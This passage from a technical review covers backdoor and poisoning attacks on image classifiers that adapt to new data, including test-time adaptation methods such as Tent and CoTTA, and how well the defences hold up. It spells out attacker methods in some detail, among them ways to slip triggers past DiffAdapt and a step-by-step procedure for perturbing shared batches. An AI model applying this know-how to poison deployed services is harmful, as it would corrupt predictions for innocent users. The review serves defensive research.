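A defence that works against existing attacks may fail once attackers plan around it. Researchers have done some tests of this on the label-based defences of 2025 and 2026. Xu and colleagues hid random parts of a clean-label trigger during training, so that the network would learn it more slowly and the model score would stay higher. They also tried poisoned images that mix features of two classes and carry the label of a third, to confuse CLIP. CGD held every variant to 2.4% or less.

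Zhu and colleagues optimised triggers against their own defence. One version made poisoned images slow to learn, another kept the decoy from learning them, and a third made their features resemble those of clean images. After training with the defence, the attacks' success rates were between 0% and 1.9%. They think the triggers failed because they transferred poorly to a network that started from new random parameters.

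Model adaptation doesn't offer that protection because it starts from the source model. If that model is publicly downloadable, the attacker can optimise the trigger on the same parameters the user will start with.

Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, describe three tricks that need only control of the training data:

- Put the trigger on some images that keep their correct labels, so that the network learns a weaker link.
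- Use only part of the trigger in training and the whole trigger in the attack.
- Make one trigger lead to different classes, depending on the image.

They report that combinations of these defeat several detectors that rely on poisoned images looking different from clean ones inside the network. Their own detector is more robust, but it uses labels.

The main text of the DiffAdapt paper doesn't report a test against an attacker who knows about DiffAdapt. Such an attacker would want predictions for the poisoned class to be about as unsteady under noise as those for other classes. To do this, they could poison only part of the class or use the first two of Mo and colleagues' tricks. They could put a faint trigger on the mugs, which leaves the predictions less steady, and use a stronger one on the deployed model. They could also choose a class that the model already finds hard, such as one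 of several similar kinds of office furniture. All of these methods would probably weaken the trojan as well as hide it, and only an experiment could show how much weaker it would be.

### Segmentation, detection and clustering

Sheng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they attacked only image classifiers. Researchers also adapt models for object detection (finding the objects in a picture) and segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel). The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* notes that attackers of these models may want to hide an object or move its outline, and that defences for classifiers don't automatically work on them.

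The attack may not carry over unchanged either. A faint cartoon covering a whole street scene would appear together with cars, road, sky and people, so the effects of these classes on the trigger weight would partly cancel, as in the toy classifier. An attacker would probably need a small trigger on or near objects of one class.

Work on unlabelled data has continued in other settings, including clustering. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (October 2026) also covers an attacker who can't access the victim's model and instead trains a surrogate on similar data.

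### What a user can do now

**Records of where each image came from** let the user remove one supplier's images and adapt the model again if someone finds a trojan. They also show whether a single supplier provided every picture of some class. Like cryptographic fingerprints, they don't reveal a trigger that was in the images from the start.

**Using several suppliers** can lower the poisoning rate, and Sheng and colleagues found that the attack succeeds less often at lower rates. If four suppliers each provide a quarter of every class, one attacker can poison at most a quarter of the mugs, and the model also trains on clean ones. However, nobody has established a safe share, and partial poisoning makes DiffAdapt's class averages less useful.

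A user with several suppliers could adapt a separate model on each one's images and compare the models' predictions in use. One model might classify a stapler with a trigger as a mug while the other three classify it as a stapler. This fails if the suppliers collude or buy their pictures from the same place, and each model would have less data to learn from. A version that takes less computation compares the adapted model with the source model. The two will often disagree, since adaptation is supposed to change some predictions, but a run of disagreements in which the adapted model always predicts the same class would be worth investigating.

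**Averaging the pictures in each class** is a simple check that needs only pseudo-labels. The objects differ from picture to picture and blur together in the average, while a fixed trigger doesn't. One class of Office-Home provides about 48 pictures for adaptation. If a pixel's brightness typically varies by 60 levels between pictures, the leftover variation in the average with a 20% Hello Kitty blend is about $0.8 \times 60/\sqrt{48} \approx 7$ levels. The cartoon can make a difference of up to 51 levels, so it should be visible. The high-contrast square of 2025 should be even clearer.

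The faint 2024 perturbation, at 10 levels or less, would be easy to miss because it is about as strong as the leftover variation. An attacker can also defeat the check by varying the trigger's position or poisoning only a few pictures. These are rough, untested calculations, but the check takes minutes.

**A small, independently collected and labelled set of images** can show that adaptation has failed or that someone has poisoned the data to make the model generally worse. It can also show whether a defence has damaged one class, if there are enough images of that class. The images need to come from someone other than the suspected supplier, or they may contain the trigger too. Measuring accuracy on this set won't reveal the trojan, which barely changes accuracy. With 200 images and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect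 such a small change.

The labelled images may be more useful for further training. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning on clean labelled data cut the attack success rate from 97.5% to 3.6% with FixMatch. With ReMixMatch, the rate after fine-tuning was 1.8%, much lower than with UPure. It is unclear how many labels this took, because the paper gives the amount as 5% of the labelled data in one place and as the labelled training set in another. For FixMatch, that training set had only 100 images.

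In the same experiments, however, the FixMatch attack still succeeded 95.0% of the time after Fine-Pruning, even though that defence includes a fine-tuning step, so the outcome must depend heavily on the settings. When Xu and colleagues gave Fine-Pruning a clean sample equal to 5% of the training data, clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 58.0% of the time. Fine-tuning an adapted model may well weaken a trojan, but a user without the trigger can't measure how much of it is left.

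## What changes when a model adapts continuously while in use?

The defences described so far need all the target images before deployment, when the user has time to adapt the model twice, average the pictures in a class or drop a supplier. Test-time adaptation leaves no time for this, because the model updates itself on each group of inputs as it arrives and returns its predictions straight away. If many people use the same service, each person's pictures also update the model that classifies everyone else's.

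### Updating on every batch

Most of these methods work through *batch normalisation*, a step in many image networks that rescales the output of each channel:

$$\mathrm{BN}(h) = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $h$ is the channel's output for one image, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are a mean and a variance, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ in training. An ordinary network keeps the mean and variance from its training images, but these may not match new images if, for example, fog lowers a channel's output in all of them. Test-time methods recompute the mean and variance from the current batch of inputs, which alone can undo part of the domain shift.

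Tent, a widely used method, also changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$. After each batch, it takes one gradient step to lower the average entropy of the predictions. This entropy is also the first term of SHOT's loss, but Tent has no diversity term to balance it. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) explains that Tent runs each batch through the network only once to save time. The predictions for a batch therefore use that batch's own mean and variance, but the $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from earlier batches.

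An attacker's images can affect the current batch through the mean and variance, which the next batch's values replace. They can also affect later batches through $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which carry over.

Even without an attacker, Tent can either lower or raise a model's error rate substantially. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, found that Tent lowered the error rate from 43.8% to 19.7% on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with artificial noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, Tent raised the error rate from 46.2% to 60.3%. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) gives several reasons for such failures. Small batches give poor estimates of the mean and variance, a batch with several kinds of domain shift has no single suitable mean, and some images produce such large gradients that the model can collapse.

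### How one user's image changes another's prediction

Suppose a channel responds to handles, and the network predicts "mug" if the normalised output is above zero and "stapler" otherwise. Let $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Each batch has four images, three from ordinary users and one from the attacker. The victim's image is the one with an output of 3 before normalisation.

| | Attacker sends an ordinary image | Attacker sends an altered image |
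|---|---|---|
| Outputs for the ordinary users' images | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Output for the attacker's image | 2 | 10 |
| Batch mean | 2 | 4 |
| Batch standard deviation | 0.71 | 3.54 |
| Victim's output after normalisation | +1.41 | −0.28 |
| Prediction for the victim's image | Mug | Stapler |

The victim's image and the network's weights are the same in both columns. A real network has many layers with thousands of channels, so the attacker has to search for images that shift the right channels.

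### The first attacks and a more realistic attacker

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Distribution Invading Attack. The attacker picks one clean image in the batch and a wrong class for it, then computes malicious images that, when included in the batch, cause the model to assign that class. On ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, the attack succeeded more than 92% of the time when malicious images made up 5% of the batch.

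That attacker knows the model's current weights and can read everyone else's images in the batch, which would probably require an insider. In most of the experiments, the attacker's calculation ignored the update to $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and changing the batch mean and variance was enough for the attack to work.

Cong and colleagues' attack, TePA, damages the model's weights. The attacker wants to make the model less accurate in general and can't see its weights or predictions, but knows roughly what data it was trained on. One of the methods they attacked, test-time training, processes one image at a time and updates the feature extractor by making it predict how far the image has been rotated. Ten poisoned images lowered the model's accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8%. Because each image was processed alone, the poisoned images must have affected later predictions by changing the weights. At a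 poisoning ratio of 0.1, accuracy fell by only 6.1 percentage points.

Su and colleagues argued that both studies might overstate the risk. They objected to the access that Wu and colleagues gave the attacker, and to TePA's schedule, in which all the poison arrives before normal use begins. They also pointed out that images computed for one batch may exploit that batch's statistics but have little effect on the adaptation process itself. Their own attacker knows only the initial weights, never sees other users' images and has to send poison while others are using the service.

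The table gives error rates on the other users' images in CIFAR-10-C. EATA skips inputs with uncertain predictions. CoTTA averages the weights over many updates, alters the images at random and occasionally resets some weights. ROID mixes the initial weights back in after each update.

| Method | No attack (%) | Distribution Invading Attack, adapted (%) | TePA, adapted (%) | Worse of Su and colleagues' two attacks (%) |
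|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7 | 26.0 | 33.8 | 73.9 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 23.4 | 45.2 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

The older attacks are fairly weak under these conditions, and Su and colleagues conclude that the methods are more robust than people had believed. That is true of CoTTA and ROID on this dataset, but Tent remains very vulnerable, since their stronger attack leaves it far worse than the unadapted model's 43.8%. On ImageNet-C, however, one standard attack raised CoTTA's error rate from 63.0% to 68.8% and ROID's from 53.4% to 59.9%.

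Keeping the current weights secret gave little protection, because the attacker can train a surrogate model on the predictions that the service returns for the attacker's own images. With one of the two attacks, Tent's error rate was 54.1% when the attacker used a surrogate and 56.8% when the attacker had the real weights.

### A trigger that works on a clean model

None of the attacks described so far uses a trigger. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) adds one, and its attack is the closest in test-time adaptation to the trojans in the rest of the literature. The model starts clean. The attacker wants it to assign any image with the trigger to one chosen class, and to treat everyone else's images much as it normally would.

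The attacker knows the initial model, perhaps because it is publicly downloadable, but not the adaptation method or the current weights. They can't see or change anyone else's inputs, so the trigger has to reach victims' images indirectly, such as through a sticker on an object that a victim photographs or a mark in content that a victim's software processes.

The attacker prepares the images for the attack in advance:

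1. They take a set of their own images and split it at random into three groups. One group gets the trigger and stands in for the victims, one carries perturbations that the attacker can adjust, and one stays clean.
2. They run the initial model on all three groups as a single batch.
3. They adjust the perturbations so that the model assigns the triggered images to the attacker's class and changes its predictions for the clean ones as little as possible.
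4. They repeat this 500 times with new random splits, then send the perturbed images to the service.

The two aims in the third step nearly always conflict. On CIFAR-10-C, adding them together gave a success rate of 37.7%, while ignoring the clean images gave 87.4% but made the attacker's class conspicuously common. Nguyen and Nguyen reached 91.0% with a rule that prioritises the attack and serves the other aim only where doing so barely weakens the attack.

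In the main experiments, 5% of the inputs are victims' images with the trigger. The trigger is either a wave pattern over the whole image or patches in its four corners. The ranges below cover five adaptation methods, including Tent and EATA.

| Dataset and network | Waves (%) | Corner patches (%) | Highest rate without the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-32 | 89.6–95.9 | 79.3–93.3 | 3.6 |
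| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-32 | 66.9–81.5 | 88.0–93.5 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 95.2–97.0 | 88.5–92.5 | 0.1 |

The last column shows the trigger's effect without the attacker's images, a comparison missing from Sheng and colleagues' attacks on offline adaptation. The trigger has almost no effect in this case, so the attack causes these errors.

The 5% figure can understate how much the attacker controls. In addition to the triggered images, the attacker's perturbed images make up half of each 200-image batch. The attacker must therefore send as many images as all the other users combined, and those images must land in the right batches. When the attacker's share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, the average attack success rate fell to about 60%. When the share was usually close to 10%, the rate was about 38%. That is still a serious failure rate for a safety-critical service, but it is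 well below the headline results.

The attack's success also depends on the network. On CIFAR-10-C, replacing the ResNet-32 with a ResNet-50 reduced the range of success rates to between 37% and 76%. The attack worked better when the images were more heavily corrupted, much as a larger domain shift seems to help an attacker in offline adaptation.

The attack is harder to notice than earlier ones, at least in the overall mix of predicted classes. Nguyen and Nguyen measured how far this mix differed from normal using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.006 for their attack and more than 0.03 for an earlier one that affected whole classes. But their attack noticeably changed how often the model's predictions for an image and an altered copy of it disagreed, so a service that monitored this might detect a problem. Neither measure shows whether other users'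 predictions are correct. For example, the mix of classes stays the same if the model labels a hundred mugs as staplers and a hundred staplers as mugs.

### Which defences hold up?

Su and colleagues added protective measures to plain entropy minimisation one at a time. They tested each combination against one attack whose images receive confident wrong predictions and another whose images receive uncertain ones. These are error rates on the other users' images in CIFAR-10-C:

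| Adaptation | Confident attack (%) | Uncertain attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation alone | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| Also skip uncertain inputs | 46.2 | 35.9 |
| Also alter the images at random | 24.0 | 20.1 |
| Also average the weights | 20.2 | 19.8 |

Skipping uncertain inputs mainly stops the attack that uses them. Random alterations are much more useful because they disturb the patterns the attacker computed. With weight averaging, each update moves the averaged model only 0.1% of the way towards the latest one, so a few bad batches have little effect.

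Nguyen and Nguyen's attack evades most of these protections. Their perturbed images receive more confident predictions than ordinary images, so skipping uncertain inputs doesn't remove them. The attack succeeded about as often against EATA and another input-filtering method as it did against Tent.

They also tested MedBN, which computes the statistics from the median of the batch instead of the mean. In the example with four images, the median of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 2.5, so the victim's output of 3 stays above it and the prediction is still "mug". But a median is reliable only while the attacker's images are a minority. If a second image with an output of 10 replaces the 2, the median becomes 6.5 and the model again predicts "stapler" for the victim's mug. An attacker with half the batch is at this limit, and the attack still succeeded 72% to 84% of the time. Nguyen and Nguyen attribute this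 instead to the shifts the attacker computes with ordinary means, which they say carry over to medians.

*Februus*, a defence that tries to remove the trigger from the input, reduced the success rate for the corner patches to between 51% and 66%.

CoTTA did best, cutting the attack's success rate to about 13%. The rate rose to about 41% when Nguyen and Nguyen applied ordinary alterations such as blurring, cropping and flipping to the attacker's images. They hadn't optimised the attack against CoTTA, so an attacker might achieve more than 41%.

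SAFER, a newer defence introduced in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026), makes several altered copies of every input, usually four, and puts each through at least one smoothing or frequency filter. It compares the network's features for the original and the copies, drops the version that agrees least with the rest, and averages the predictions for the others, giving more weight to those that agree. Tent or another method then adapts the model using this average. A small adversarial perturbation should survive best in the unfiltered original, so SAFER often drops the original.

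Koziak and Guo tested SAFER on three image collections with several visual styles, including PACS and Office-Home. On PACS, perturbing every image cut Tent's average accuracy from 85.4% to 27.8%. SAFER raised it to 79.8% and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. JPEG compression alone reached 75.8%, so a simpler method can achieve most of the gain. On Office-Home's real-world photographs, SAFER raised accuracy under attack from 4.0% to 60.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 73.4% to 68.6%.

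These experiments use adversarial examples with perturbations of at most 8 of 255 brightness levels and no trigger. When every image is perturbed, there are no innocent users to protect. SAFER's filters might weaken the perturbations in Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, but waves or patches could well survive them. Koziak and Guo also report that SAFER's protection collapsed against an attack designed to account for its alterations.

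A service could avoid the shared statistics by giving each user a separate batch. *Adapt in the Wild* suggests that each batch would then contain fewer kinds of domain shift, but that many users would send too few images for a good estimate of the mean and variance. Methods that adapt to one image and then discard the change also avoid shared statistics, although Wu and colleagues note that they usually perform worse.

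### A passing effect or a lasting trojan?

In Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, the attacker computes the perturbations with the model's weights held fixed, and the attack works when the attacker's and victim's images share a batch. The attacker supplies at least a tenth of that batch in every experiment. Most of the effect therefore probably comes from the batch statistics and disappears with the next batch, although Nguyen and Nguyen call the result backdoor-like and it looks just like a trojan to the victim.

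If the effect is only in the batch, there may be nothing in the saved weights for a method like CLP to find, and resetting the model won't help the service's owner if the attacker is still sending images. However, the attacker has to send images each time for the attack to work. A trojan in the weights would keep working after the attacker had left, but a reset would remove it.

CoTTA cut the attack's success rate from around 90% to 13%, which complicates this explanation because averaging the weights shouldn't do much against an effect that runs entirely through batch statistics. The weight updates may contribute more than the attacker's calculation suggests, or CoTTA's random alterations may have caused the drop. A direct test would be to stop sending the attacker's images but keep sending the triggered ones. If the success rate fell to its normal level in the next batch, the effect was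 temporary.

TePA and *R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) both show that a cruder kind of lasting damage is possible. The attack in *R.I.P* needs no altered images. The attacker picks a class, notes which of its images the model gets wrong and sends those images again. The model trains on its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them, until it may stop predicting the class altogether. Hoang and colleagues say the only remedy then is to reset the weights.

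In their simulation, the model collapsed completely only when it also trained on randomly altered copies, because these spread each mistake over a wider area. Random alteration was among the most effective protections in Su and colleagues' experiments, so it seems to help against computed perturbations but worsen this simpler attack. Slower updates reduced the damage.

The damage can also spread from one device to others. In *federated* test-time adaptation, each device adapts a copy of a shared model to its own inputs and sends the change to a server, which averages the changes and sends every device the new model. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls one device and sees only that device's data and the shared model. The server includes the poisoned change in the average, and every other device starts its next round from the result. If ten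 devices count equally, the attacker's change has only a tenth of the weight, but it reaches people who never shared a batch with the attacker. The paper reports substantial, persistent losses of accuracy on honest devices.

All these lasting effects are general losses of accuracy. Planting a trojan is more delicate, since the weights have to link one pattern to one class without changing how the model handles other inputs. Sheng and colleagues list online adaptation as a limitation of their work and say that its small updates make a trojan harder to implant. Cong and colleagues give similar reasons why poisoning is harder at test time than in training: the model usually trains on each input only once, ordinary inputs keep arriving between the poisoned ones, and most methods update only a small part of the network. Tent can strengthen a channel that already responds to a trigger, but it can't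 build a new filter to detect one.

Small updates alone only delay the attack, as the toy classifier from earlier roughly illustrates. With the content weight fixed, the trigger weight passed 0.5 within five updates, enough to flip the prediction for the doubtful stapler. With steps a hundredth of the size, this takes about 480 updates, and a busy service might process that many batches in a day.

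Su and colleagues' version of CoTTA's random reset gives each weight a 1% chance of returning to its initial value at every update. On average, this pulls the trigger weight 1% of the way back to zero per update. With the small steps, the weight levels off at about 0.11, well below 0.5. With the original large steps, it still reaches about 2.1, so the resets work only when the steps are small.

Sheng and colleagues' view is therefore plausible, and Nguyen and Nguyen's results don't contradict it, because an attacker who can shift the batch statistics doesn't need to implant anything. But nobody in these studies tried a prolonged attack, in which someone sends triggered pictures of one class to a Tent-style service for thousands of batches, then stops and checks whether the trigger still works.
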